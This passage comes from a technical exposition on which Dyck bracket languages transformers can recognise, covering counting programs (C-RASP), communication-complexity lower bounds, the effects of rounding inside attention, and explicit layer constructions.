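2. For each depth d from 1 to D and each type t, count the type-t opening brackets that raised the height from d − 1 to d. Separately, count the type-t closing brackets that lowered it from d to d − 1.
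3. Mark a violation wherever H is below 0 or above D, or some depth and type has more closings than openings so far.
4. Accept if there has been no violation anywhere and the final height is 0.

On `([)]`, the relevant values are:

| | `(` | `[` | `)` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height H | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `(` at depth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `)` at depth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` at depth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
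| `]` at depth 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `(` at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| `[` at depth 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `]` at depth 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 |

The round closing bracket lowers the height from 2 to 1, so it counts as a closing at depth 2. No round bracket has opened at that depth, so the program records a violation. The last bracket causes another violation because no square bracket has opened at depth 1. The final height is 0, so a check of the height alone would accept the string.

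The method works because openings and closings at any one depth alternate. After the height rises from 1 to 2, it cannot do so again until it has fallen back to 1. The nth closing bracket at a given depth therefore pairs with the nth opening bracket at that depth. Before the first mismatched pair, each type has equal numbers of openings and closings at that depth, so the wrong closing bracket gives its own type more closings than openings.

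The program has to check this at every prefix. In the string `(][)`, for example, all four brackets are at depth 1, and the full string has one opening and one closing bracket of each type. The mismatch appears only in the prefix `(]`, which has a `]` but no `[`. This check is the third level of counting, after the height and the counts for each depth and type. The program therefore has formula depth 3, which gives a three-layer transformer for every k and D. Altabaa and colleagues show that three levels are enough, but not that fewer would fail.

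At any point in a valid string, the number of opening brackets of a given type and depth minus the number of closing ones is 0 or 1. After `([`, the difference is 1 for round brackets at depth 1 and for square brackets at depth 2, and 0 otherwise. Together, these differences give the list of open brackets. For Dyck-(20,10), the program needs 400 such counts and three others, while the smallest finite-state machine has about ten trillion states.

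The three recognisers for Dyck-(k,D) compare as follows:

| | Cancelling pairs | Depth first, then matching | Counting by depth and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | D + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention | hard, in both directions | uniform, then hard | uniform |
| Position code | i/n, or none with a strict mask and suitable tie-breaking | i/n | none |
| Numbers per position in each layer | about log k | about log k | about kD |

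A transformer that counts can do without hard attention, but it needs much wider vectors. The extra width hardly matters for the few levels of nesting in ordinary sentences, unless there are very many bracket types.

### One layer needs a very wide network

Position codes allow a single layer to take account of order, but Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues prove that such a network must be very large. For strings of length N in Dyck-(2,2), the width m and the number of heads H must satisfy

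m · H ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N))

where p is the number of bits per number. The network therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the string.

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, both know the network. Alice sees only the symbols at odd positions of the string, and Bob sees the rest. An attention head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Each person can work out their own share of both sums, so they need to exchange only a few numbers per head to find the network's answer. This takes at most 3mH(p + log N) bits in total.

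But the bracket problem requires much more communication. In strings of adjacent pairs, such as `()[][]()`, Alice sees all the opening brackets and Bob all the closing ones, and the string is valid only if their lists of bracket types match at every position. By a standard result, checking whether two lists of N/2 bits are equal takes at least N/2 bits of communication. For Dyck-(2,2), Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues raise this minimum to N − 1 bits, which gives the bound.

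It matters that Alice and Bob see alternating positions. If Alice had the first half of the string and Bob the second, she would only have to tell him which brackets were still open, and there are at most two. A recurrent network passes on the same information as it reads from left to right, so a network of constant size can recognise the language.

The bound is weak for short strings. With 16-bit numbers, the product of the width and the number of heads must be at least 13 for strings of 1,000 symbols and about 1,020 for strings of 100,000. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues also show that this kind of communication argument cannot produce a similar bound for two layers. Neither their result nor the three-layer constructions settle whether two layers can recognise the language when it has two or more bracket types and allows nesting to depth 2 or more.

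### Does hard attention need position codes?

Yao and colleagues also published a theorem that a hard-attention network cannot recognise Dyck-(k,2) unless its numbers have at least on the order of log n bits of precision. Their intuition was that a less precise network cannot give all n positions different codes.

The B-RASP program for D = 2 contradicts this. It compiles into a hard-attention network without position codes, and the network's vectors take only finitely many values, so a fixed number of bits is enough at every length. Yang, Chiang and Angluin point out the contradiction and report that Binghui Peng, a co-author of the earlier paper, has said that a lemma in its proof is false.

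The published bound explicitly covers heads that look left, right or both ways, so different masks do not explain the conflict. The problem is in how the proof treats ties. Its lemma says that we can fix a few symbols of the input so that, after the next layer, the vector at each position depends only on the symbol there. To prove this, Yao and colleagues rank all possible vectors by score, ordering tied vectors arbitrarily. But in the star-free networks, which vector wins a tie depends on the vectors' positions in the string.

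According to the lemma, at fixed precision, we can stop a head's output from depending on other symbols by fixing a number of symbols that does not grow with the length of the string. The head that reads the previous symbol is a simple counterexample. It gives every earlier position the same score and selects the closest one. To make its output independent of other symbols, we would have to fix the symbol before every free position, or about half of the string.

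The bound therefore does not hold for hard attention in general. The two constructions by Yao and colleagues need about log n bits because they find the closest bracket by comparing values of j/n, but a tie-breaking rule can find it without those comparisons. Softmax attention has no such rule and splits its weight equally between tied positions, so a trained network would have to find the closest bracket by other means, such as position codes, or avoid the search by counting.

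### Which regular languages can counting define?

C-RASP can define every Dyck-(k,D), but not the star-free language "contains `((`". Yang, Veseli and colleagues worked out exactly which regular languages it can define, and bounded nesting is the basic component of all of them.

Their method groups strings by effect. Two strings have the same effect if replacing one with the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string is in the language. Dyck-(1,1), which consists of `()`, `()()` and so on, has six effects: those of the empty string, `(`, `)`, `()` and `)(`, and one shared by strings such as `((` that no valid string can contain. The effects, together with the rule for combining them, form the language's syntactic monoid, which is finite exactly when the language is regular.

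Yang, Veseli and colleagues prove that the regular languages in C-RASP are those we can build from machines for bounded nesting with one bracket type. We can connect these machines in a cascade, where each machine reads every symbol together with the current states of the machines before it, and combine their results with "and", "or" and "not". The program for several bracket types has this form. The first machine tracks the height, and each later machine tracks one combination of depth and type, with a difference that is always 0 or 1.

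The classical theory builds finite machines from other components. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite machine can be built as a cascade of simple groups, which count in cycles, and flip-flops. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory that some symbols set, others clear and the rest leave unchanged. C-RASP cannot define either component. We saw this for PARITY, which needs a cycle of length two, and for the strings whose last symbol other than *e* is a *b*, which need a flip-flop. A bounded counter avoids this problem because each closing bracket undoes one opening bracket, so the program never has to discard the earlier part of the string.

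The characterisation gives a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can define a given regular language. The procedure searches for counters that add or subtract fixed whole numbers as the string is read and stay within fixed limits. Later counters can use the values of earlier ones. The language is in C-RASP if the counters eventually distinguish all the effects, and it is not if some effects remain indistinguishable and no further counter helps. Unbounded counters don't help, because beyond some point their exact values no longer affect any comparison in the formula.

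Yang, Veseli and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar-looking languages. The first consists of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and the second of strings built from *ab* and *aabb*.

- With *ab* and *bbaa*, the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s is −1 after *b* and again after *bba*, although different symbols must follow. A second counter can separate the two cases. It goes up by one when a *b* brings the difference to −2, and down by one when an *a* brings it to 0. It is 0 after *b*, 1 after *bba* and 0 again at the end of the block, so it stays within limits, and the language is in C-RASP.
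- With *ab* and *aabb*, the difference is 1 after *a* and again after *aab*. A similar counter would go up when an *a* brings the difference to 2, and down when a *b* brings it to 0. But the block *ab* also ends with a *b* that brings the difference to 0, so the counter falls by one with every *ab* and has no lower limit. No other counter works, because this language contains a flip-flop. From either of the two points, reading *ba* leads to the first, and reading *baab* leads to the second.

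A simpler test rules out many languages without searching for counters. C-RASP cannot define a language if two strings have different effects, repeating either one adds nothing, and whichever comes later erases the effect of the other. For "contains `((`", the strings `)` and `)(` are such a pair, because all that matters after either one is whether the last symbol was an opening bracket. A language must also be star-free to pass the test. Some languages that pass are still not in C-RASP, so only the full procedure can confirm that a language is in C-RASP.

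The procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of effects, which can be far larger than the number of states in the machine. It is still remarkable that the procedure exists, because many questions about C-RASP programs are undecidable. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that even at formula depth 2, no algorithm can tell whether a program accepts any string, because such programs can encode whole-number equations that no general method can solve. The decision procedure avoids this difficulty because it takes a finite machine as input instead of a program.

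Yang, Veseli and colleagues also compare these languages with a smaller class, the R-trivial languages, whose smallest machines never return to a state they have left. C-RASP can define every R-trivial language. Even Dyck-(1,1) is not R-trivial, because its machine moves back and forth between depths 0 and 1. Transformers that also round the sums inside attention can therefore no longer recognise brackets with bounded nesting.

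## Rounding inside attention

The two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1 rounds its numbers almost everywhere, but it keeps the sums inside attention exact however long the string gets, which no real computer can do. If the network rounds inside attention too, it can no longer recognise Dyck-1 or any bracket language with bounded nesting, even the one that contains only `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which languages it can still recognise.

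### Why the weights vanish

Attention computes a weighted average. The network can add up the weighted values and then divide by the total weight, or it can divide each weight by the total first and then add up the weighted values. With exact numbers, both orders give the same result. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues define both kinds of transformer, and the main difference is whether the network rounds the weights after dividing and before adding.

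Suppose all numbers are multiples of 1/16 and rounding goes down. A uniform attention head averages over 600 opening brackets with the value 1 and 400 closing brackets with the value −1. If it adds the values before dividing, it gets 200/1,000, which rounds to 3/16. If it divides first, every weight is 1/1,000, which rounds to zero, so the result is zero for this and any other string of 1,000 brackets.

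In this example, at most 16 positions can have a nonzero weight, because each such weight is at least 1/16 and their sum cannot exceed 1. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the smallest positive number the network can represent. Li and Cotterell call this the maximum attention span. A head can still single out a few positions anywhere in a long string, but it can't average over all the positions.

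### One temporal operator

Attention with rounding can still detect that something has happened before. The formula "previously φ" is true at a position if φ was true at some strictly earlier one. Li and Cotterell prove that transformers with softmax attention, a strict causal mask, no position encoding and fixed precision throughout recognise exactly the languages definable with symbol tests, "and", "not" and this one operator. The network's answer and the formula's truth value are both read at an end marker after the last symbol.

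For example, "previously (*open* and not previously anything)" defines the strings that start with an opening bracket. "Previously (*close* and previously *close*)" is true when there have been at least two closing brackets. Counting each further bracket takes one more nested "previously", so the logic can count up to any fixed number but cannot compare two counts that grow with the string.

That is enough to describe such a network. As in the translation into TL[#], truth tables describe most of the network, and only the sums in attention need a new argument. The total weight is a sum of nonnegative numbers, and Li and Cotterell treat it as depending only on how many terms of each size there are, up to some fixed limit. The weighted sum of the values has a bounded number of nonzero terms, so a formula can list all the combinations.

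The other direction looks harder. To compute "previously *close*", a head would attend uniformly to all earlier closing brackets, but if there are too many of them their weights vanish and the head returns zero, as if there had been none. Li and Cotterell get round this with a second layer. Here is their method on `()()()()` with an attention span of 2:

| | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | end |
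|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket here | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer one detects an earlier closing bracket | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Mark: both of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer two detects an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer detects something | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

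Layer one fails at the bold entries, which have three or more earlier closing brackets. But a closing bracket gets a mark only while layer one still works, so there are never more marks than the attention span allows. Layer two can therefore always detect them, and the last row is correct everywhere.

As with hard attention, the class of languages a network can recognise gets smaller if each position can also attend to itself. Li and Cotterell's example is the set of strings that begin with two opening brackets, which such a network cannot recognise without a start symbol.

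### A run that never returns

A regular language is definable in this logic exactly when it is R-trivial, which means that its smallest deterministic automaton never returns to a state it has left. The automaton may stay in a state for any number of symbols.

A machine that passes the test can change state only a limited number of times. A formula can describe each state by the symbol that led into it and the fact that no symbol leading out of it has appeared since. The machine for "starts with an opening bracket" passes because its state is fixed after the first symbol, but there is no limit on how often the machine for "ends with a closing bracket" may have to change state, so it fails.

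Dyck-(1,1), or (*ab*)\* in letters, also fails because its machine moves back and forth between states 0 and 1. The machine for any other Dyck-(k,D) also returns to its start state after `()`, so the language still fails with a higher depth limit or more bracket types.

We can also see this without machines. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with at most K nested operators (for K of at least 1) cannot distinguish K copies of `()` from the same string with one more `(` at the end. Take K = 2. The inner operator can tell only which symbols have occurred before a given position. In `()()` there are four kinds of position:

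- an opening bracket with nothing before it
- a closing bracket with only opening brackets before it
- an opening bracket with both kinds before it
- a closing bracket with both kinds before it

The final bracket in `()()(` is an opening bracket with both kinds of bracket before it, and `()()` already contains such a bracket. The outer operator can detect only whether a kind of position occurs, so the formula gives both strings the same answer, although only `()()` is balanced. A third operator would separate these two strings but not the next longer pair.

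Reading the answer at the last bracket instead of the end marker would make "ends with a closing bracket" definable, but not Dyck-(1,1). For the same reason as before, the formula could not distinguish K copies of `()` followed by `()` from K copies of `()` followed by `(()`.

A position encoding that distinguishes odd positions from even ones lets the network recognise Dyck-(1,1). The network only has to check that every opening bracket is at an odd position, every closing bracket is at an even one, and the length is even. This works only because the brackets strictly alternate. With a nesting limit of 2, the argument from the last two paragraphs applies again, now to copies of `(())` with or without a final `((`. These pieces all have even length, so knowing which positions are odd doesn't help.

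### Attention to the previous symbol

Some transformers use local attention, in which a head attends only to a short window of recent positions. People usually adopt it to save computation. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell show that local attention also adds expressive power. A head whose window contains only the previous position provides the operator "yesterday", and a network with both local and ordinary heads corresponds to the logic with "previously" and "yesterday".

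This is enough for Dyck-(1,1), because the logic can check the first and last brackets and rule out `((` and `))`. The network needs only the previous bracket, because one bracket is open after `(` and none are open after `)`.

With a nesting limit of 2, which gives the language (*a*(*ab*)\**b*)\*, the previous bracket is no longer enough, and neither is any fixed number of recent ones. The strings `()()()` and `(()()()` end in the same six symbols, but only the second has an open bracket. The "previously" operator can reach further back, but the string can switch between nesting depths 0 and 1 any number of times, with a long run of `()` after each switch. The operator can detect that both kinds of switch have happened, but not which was most recent.

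The exact test for the combined logic looks for two states in the smallest machine with these properties:

- A run can get from each state to the other.
- Some nonempty string, the same for both, leads each state back to itself.

The language is not definable if such a pair exists. For D = 2, states 0 and 1 are such a pair, with the string `()`, which is legal in both states and returns each to itself. The same argument covers every higher limit. For D = 1, no such string exists, because it would have to begin with `(` to be legal in state 0 and with `)` to be legal in state 1. Local attention therefore makes the language definable for D = 1 but not for any higher limit.

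Li and Cotterell prove that, without position encodings, heads with a window of two positions are strictly weaker than heads with a window of one, because a head with the larger window cannot distinguish between the two positions. The comparison does not limit the number of layers, since imitating a window of k positions with windows of one can take k layers. Local heads cannot replace ordinary ones, because a network with only local heads can use at most a fixed number of symbols at the end of the string.

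Li and Cotterell also tested the combination on English text, using a 12-layer model trained from scratch on a small corpus. Giving half the heads a window of one lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, and larger models may behave differently.

### Counting without subtraction

We can also describe the effect of rounding inside attention as a restriction on C-RASP. In the positive fragment of C-RASP, a program can add counts, multiply them by positive whole numbers and compare the result with a constant, but it cannot subtract. It can check for at least five opening brackets, but not for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, because that requires comparing the difference between two counts with zero. Lines 3 and 6 of the program for Dyck-1 also require subtraction,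 as does the check that at most D brackets are open.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the positive fragment defines the same languages as the logic with "previously". A comparison such as #[*open*] + #[*close*] ≥ 2 holds in three cases: at least two opening brackets, at least two closing brackets, or at least one of each. Each case requires only counting up to a constant, which nested operators can do.

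The positive fragment gives a better idea of how many layers a network needs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a string of exactly 1,000 *a*'s. A formula with "previously" needs 1,000 nested operators, and translating it yields a network of at least 1,000 layers. In the positive fragment, the single count #[Q_a] = 1,000 is enough, which suggests one layer, and the paper reports that one layer is enough in experiments.

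Positive programs are also easier to analyse. If a positive program accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the program's size. An algorithm can therefore check whether a positive program accepts anything, which no algorithm can do for full C-RASP.

Every language in the positive fragment is star-free, and Altabaa and colleagues place the star-free languages inside AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. This gives another proof that the fragment cannot define Dyck-1, which lies outside AC0. Position encodings do not change this, because with fixed precision they amount to extra tests on positions, and first-order logic with any such tests still defines only languages in AC0. They can help with bounded nesting, which is in AC0, but not with unlimited nesting.

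### Which arithmetic is closer to real hardware?

Neither model describes a real computer exactly. Computers round sums as they go, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses a head that reads from left to right and keeps two running sums in floating-point numbers, one for the weighted values and one for the weights, and divides the first by the second only at the end. Transformers built from such heads recognise only star-free languages, and they can recognise all of them if the other parts of the network can compute any function. That makes every Dyck-(k,D) recognisable again, but not Dyck-1.

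The extra power comes from rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 33,554,432 changes nothing, because the next representable number is 4 away. Suppose the running sum of values is 1 and the next two values are 33,554,432 and −33,554,432. The first addition loses the 1, and the second brings the sum to 0. The same two values would reset any other small sum to 0, and a later value of 1 could then set it to 1. If the sum of weights is already so large that further additions leave it unchanged, the head has a one-bit memory, or flip-flop. If the head instead ignores every position whose weight is too small to change the sum of weights, it no longer has this memory, and Nowak and colleagues recover Li and Cotterell's limit.

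Training seems unlikely to produce a model that uses rounding errors as memory. The construction also depends on adding numbers strictly from left to right, whereas real software usually adds them in blocks. But it shows that Li and Cotterell's conclusion about bounded nesting depends on a detail of the arithmetic, not just on the number of bits being fixed.

For practical purposes it matters more at what length the arithmetic starts to fail. With rounding to the nearest value, the limits for common number formats are:

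| Format | A weight of 1/n becomes zero from about | A running count of ones gets stuck at |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (4 exponent bits, 3 fraction bits) | n = 1,024 | 16 |
| 16-bit half precision | n = 34 million | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with a wider range) | n > 10³⁷ | 256 |
| 32-bit | n > 10³⁷ | 16,777,216 |

The case for exact sums depends on the last row. Software commonly keeps the running sums in 32-bit numbers even when it stores everything else in 16 bits. Nowak and colleagues also note that computing attention in a single pass and dividing at the end is standard in algorithms such as FlashAttention. The software then never has to represent a weight of 1/n as a separate number. For an input of a million tokens, a head that counts brackets with equal weights would get exact totals. At that length, the model with exact sums better describes what attention can compute, although the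 network still has to detect the tiny difference between an average of zero and an average of 1/n.

The case for rounding throughout is strongest when we take "every length" literally. A given machine has a fixed number of bits, so its sums fail once the input is long enough, and no fixed network on it can recognise Dyck-1 at all lengths. With low-precision formats, this happens at much shorter lengths. If a system stored its finished attention weights in the 8-bit format without rescaling them, a uniform head would stop working at about a thousand tokens.

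Up to any chosen length, the two models can recognise the same sets of strings, but their programs may differ in size. Zetzsche and colleagues show how to convert any C-RASP program into a positive one that accepts the same strings up to length n, with a size polynomial in n and the size of the original. For the balance condition and strings of up to 1,000 brackets, we could list 501 cases, from no brackets of either kind to 500 of each. The list has to grow with the maximum length, while the comparison #[*open*] = #[*close*] stays the same. A network that has learned the comparison, unlike one that has learned the list, can therefore work on longer strings than it was trained on.

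Experiments do not clearly favour either model. Small transformers succeed on MAJORITY, which is outside AC0, and this is evidence against the model that rounds throughout. The networks that Li and Cotterell trained on Dyck-(1,1) failed on longer strings, as their theorem predicts, but rounding inside attention cannot be the reason, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and the test strings were far too short for any attention weights to round to zero.

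## Two or more types of bracket

With exact sums inside attention, two layers can check nesting of any depth if there is only one type of bracket. With two types, no fixed number of layers is enough for the transformers that TL[#] describes, because no formula in that logic defines Dyck-2. Yang and Chiang suspected this in 2024, and an argument about communication has since proved it. Transformers outside this class can recognise Dyck-k for any k if they can use a count to choose where to attend.

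### Comparing two bit strings with brackets

Suppose Alice has an N-bit string u and Bob has an N-bit string v. Alice writes her bits as opening brackets, `(` for 0 and `[` for 1. Bob writes his bits in reverse order as closing brackets, `)` for 0 and `]` for 1. Closing brackets have to match the opening ones in reverse order, so Alice's brackets followed by Bob's form a string in Dyck-2 exactly when u = v.

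For example, if N = 3 and u = 011, the first half is `([[`. If v is also 011, Bob's half is `]])`, and the full string `([[]])` is in Dyck-2. If v is 101, his half is `])]`, and the full string `([[])]` is not in Dyck-2, because the fifth bracket is round but the most recent unclosed bracket is square.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a single message, and he must then decide whether their two strings are equal. She needs N bits, because she might have any of 2ᴺ strings. If she has fewer than 2ᴺ possible messages, two different strings u and u′ lead to the same message. When Bob's string is u, he cannot tell whether Alice has u or u′, so he gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

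### How little a C-RASP program carries forward

If a C-RASP program with m counting operations defined Dyck-2, Alice and Bob could use it to compare their strings by sending a much shorter message.

1. Alice runs the program on her half and records the value of each count at position N. Each value is a whole number from 0 to N.
2. She sends Bob these m numbers.
3. Bob continues from position N + 1. He can see the symbols in his own half. To find a count at position i, he takes Alice's number and adds the positions from N + 1 to i where the inner condition holds. He goes through the operations in the order of the program, so he always knows the inner condition before he needs the count.
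4. The value of the last line at the last position tells him whether the string is in Dyck-2, and therefore whether u = v.

Alice can send at most (N + 1)ᵐ different messages here. Since m depends on the program and not on the length of the string, this is less than 2ᴺ for large N, but we have just seen that she needs at least 2ᴺ. So no C-RASP program defines Dyck-2. The same is true for more than two types of bracket, because a program for them would also define Dyck-2 when run on strings that use only two types.

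The case N = 3 shows how the program loses information. Consider a program with three counts: the round opening brackets so far, the square ones so far, and the positions so far at which square opening brackets outnumber round ones. (Counts of closing brackets are all zero at the halfway point.)

| Alice's bits | Her half | Round | Square | Positions with more square than round | Matching second half |
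|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | `(((` | 3 | 0 | 0 | `)))` |
| 001 | `(([` | **2** | **1** | **0** | `]))` |
| 010 | `([(` | **2** | **1** | **0** | `)])` |
| 011 | `([[` | 1 | 2 | 1 | `]])` |
| 100 | `[((` | 2 | 1 | 1 | `))]` |
| 101 | `[([` | 1 | 2 | 2 | `])]` |
| 110 | `[[(` | 1 | 2 | 3 | `)]]` |
| 111 | `[[[` | 0 | 3 | 3 | `]]]` |

The halves `(([` and `([(` produce the same three numbers. If Bob has `)])`, the program returns the same answer for `(([)])` and `([()])`, although only the second is in Dyck-2.

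We can fix this with a fourth count, the number of positions where round brackets outnumber square ones. It is 3 for `(([` and 2 for `([(`, so the four counts together now distinguish all eight halves. But four counts are too few for larger N. At N = 17 they have at most 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations of values, fewer than the 131,072 possible halves, so any program with four counts misclassifies some string of 34 brackets. By the same calculation, any program with 100 counts misclassifies some string of 1,994 brackets.

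Huang and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound of this kind directly for an idealised transformer. Its queries and keys fall into a fixed number of groups, however long the string is, so Alice only has to send a combined value vector for each group of keys. Their model may also use position information that is periodic, such as whether a position is even, or local, such as which symbol came just before, but neither helps with Dyck-2. The same theorem rules out copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) applied the theorem to Dyck-k in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, a study of which formal languages are useful for training language models.

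### Shuffle-Dyck needs only counts

Shuffle-Dyck-k drops the requirement that brackets of different types nest properly, and counting is then enough. For each type t, the formula has two parts:

- #[*open*ₜ] = #[*close*ₜ]
- #[ #[*open*ₜ] < #[*close*ₜ] ] = 0

These are the two conditions for Dyck-1, applied to one type at a time. The formula has depth 2 for every k, so two layers are enough. It correctly accepts `([)]`. After `([[`, it accepts the closing brackets `)`, `]` and `]` in any order, so Bob only needs to know how many brackets of each type Alice has opened.

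We can compare the bracket languages by how much Bob needs to know about the first N symbols:

| Language | What Alice has to send | Approximate number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the number of open brackets, and whether there has been an error | log₂ N |
| Shuffle-Dyck-k | the same for each type | k · log₂ N |
| Dyck-(k,D) | the list of open brackets, at most D of them | D · log₂ k |
| Dyck-k, for k ≥ 2 | the list of open brackets, up to N of them | N · log₂ k |

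Only the last row grows in proportion to N. But a short message doesn't guarantee that C-RASP can define a language. Alice needs to send just one bit for PARITY, yet no C-RASP program defines that language.

Shuffle-Dyck-k is harder to generate than Dyck-k. Hayakawa and Sato give a three-layer network that recognises Shuffle-Dyck-k with vectors whose width grows like log k, but their three-layer generator needs a width proportional to k. They also prove that no network can generate the language if its width grows more slowly than k/log k. A generator has to mark every closing bracket that may come next. In Dyck-k there is at most one, but in Shuffle-Dyck-k the legal closing brackets can form any of 2ᵏ sets.

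### Which transformers the argument covers

Transformers with fixed precision outside attention and no position encoding cannot recognise Dyck-2, because they are equivalent to TL[#], which cannot define it. Adding layers increases the number of counts, but that number still does not depend on the length of the string.

The argument fails if the number of different queries a network can form grows with string length. Checking each of Bob's closing brackets in the combined string requires the type of a different opening bracket in Alice's half. If a head can search for the opening bracket at each nesting depth from 1 to N, the answers are exactly Alice's N bits, so she has no short summary to send. Huang and colleagues note that their bound does not hold for multilayer transformers in general, citing a proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

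Precise position encodings can also provide many different queries. If each position i can attend to position 2N + 1 − i, every bracket attends to its partner in all the strings used in the proof, much as in the hard-attention network for palindromes. This doesn't solve Dyck-2, because in most bracket strings the position alone does not determine the partner, and the network has to use the nesting depth to locate it.

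### Dyck-k is inside the known upper bound

A threshold circuit can check Dyck-k by examining pairs of positions. It first computes the nesting depth at every position, which only requires counting. Then, for each opening bracket and each later closing bracket, it checks whether the two are partners and, if so, whether they have the same type. The number of pairs grows with the square of the string's length, so the circuit has polynomial size. Since it also has a constant number of levels, Dyck-k is in TC0.

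We can write the same check in FO(M), first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Formulas in this logic use variables for positions and can express that something holds at more than half of them, or compare the numbers of positions with different properties. FO(M) defines exactly the languages in the uniform version of TC0, in which one simple procedure produces the circuits for all lengths. For Dyck-k we take the balance and prefix conditions and add a third. For every closing bracket at position i, there must be an earlier opening bracket at position j such that:

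- the two brackets have the same type
- depth(j) = depth(i) + 1
- no opening bracket between them has the same nesting depth as j

In `([)]`, the nesting depths after each bracket are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The round closing bracket lowers the depth from 2 to 1, so it must match the latest opening bracket at depth 2. That bracket is square, so the string is not balanced.

Hu and colleagues also correctly state that Dyck-k is definable in FO(M), but the formula they print rejects every nonempty string because it requires every bracket, including opening brackets, to close an earlier one. Limiting this requirement to closing brackets would not fix the formula, because its pairing method leaves the first closing bracket of `(())` without a partner.

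William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that FO(M) can define every language that a log-precision transformer recognises. This upper bound rules out languages outside TC0, probably including the set of true Boolean formulas, but it cannot show that a transformer recognises a language inside TC0, such as Dyck-k. According to Huang and colleagues, nobody knows whether transformers can recognise everything in TC0. Showing that a transformer can recognise Dyck-k therefore requires constructing one.

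### Two variables are not enough

The formula for Dyck-k compares the nesting depths at positions i and j. Each depth is a count over positions, so the comparison needs a third variable for counting while i and j stay fixed. In TL[#], only counts at the same position can be compared.

TL[#] is part of two-variable majority logic, in which a formula may use only two variables but may reuse them. To translate #[φ] at position x, we count the positions y up to x where φ is true. If φ contains another count, that count can reuse x, because φ depends only on y.

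Two-variable majority logic can define more languages than TL[#] because it can also count positions to the right. For example, no TL[#] formula defines the set of strings over *a*, *b* and *e* whose last symbol other than *e* is a *b*. A two-variable formula can define this set by requiring that some *b* has no *a* to its right.

Even so, two-variable majority logic cannot define Dyck-2 if order is the only relation it can use between positions. Alice and Bob now have to take turns, because the truth of a formula in Alice's half can depend on Bob's. At each level of counting, each tells the other how many positions in their own half satisfy each inner formula, so that both can work out the next level. They exchange a fixed number of messages of about log N bits each, but comparing two N-bit strings takes at least N bits, even when both can send messages.

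### Attending to the right nesting depth

The positive results use the method from the second construction for bounded nesting. The network computes nesting depth by averaging, and a later layer uses that depth to find the opening bracket that must be closed next.

Yao and colleagues extend their two-layer generator from Dyck-(k,D) to Dyck-k by replacing the limit D with the maximum length n. Layer one again turns the nesting depth d into a direction, now at the angle arctan(d/(n + 2 − d)), and the dot product for two different depths is at least 1/(10n²) below 1. In layer two, position i gives position j the score

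20 · (direction i · direction j) + j/n³ + 2oⱼ

where oⱼ is again 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The middle term never exceeds 1/n², so the preference for later positions cannot outweigh a difference in nesting depth.

This network needs about log n bits of precision, a width of about log k, layer normalisation, and the position inputs i/n, i/n³ and n. It stops opening brackets when the remaining length is just enough to close those already open, so it generates the strings of Dyck-k up to length n. Yao and colleagues introduce the result as recognition in the appendix, but the theorem and the construction concern generation. Two opening brackets at the same nesting depth can have scores that differ by only 2/n³, or 0.000002 for n = 100. Ordinary softmax would give them almost equal weight, and Yao and colleagues treat the head as a hard-attention head. They also warn that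 training may not find such a network.

Hayakawa and Sato do without position encodings. Their recogniser has five layers:

1. Layer one attends to the start symbol and to all other symbols, and compares the two shares. The result is a direction that represents the position i, at the angle arctan(i/c) for some constant c.
2. Layer two represents the nesting depth d in the same way, at the angle arctan(d/c).
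3. Layer three does this for d + 1, the depth of the opening bracket that a closing bracket should match.
4. In layer four, each closing bracket attends to the latest opening bracket at depth d + 1 and compares types. If there is no such bracket, it attends to the start symbol, which has no type, so the comparison fails.
5. Layer five looks for a failed comparison anywhere in the string and checks that the final nesting depth is zero.

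The first three layers do not depend on one another. Each quantity needs its own layer because the architecture has only one attention head and one normalisation step per layer.

The string `[()(])` is in Shuffle-Dyck-2 but not in Dyck-2. On this string, layer four does the following:

| | `[` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
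| Depth to search for | – | – | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Opening brackets at that depth | – | – | 2 | – | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| Type of the latest one | – | – | round | – | round | square |
| Same type | – | – | yes | – | **no** | **no** |

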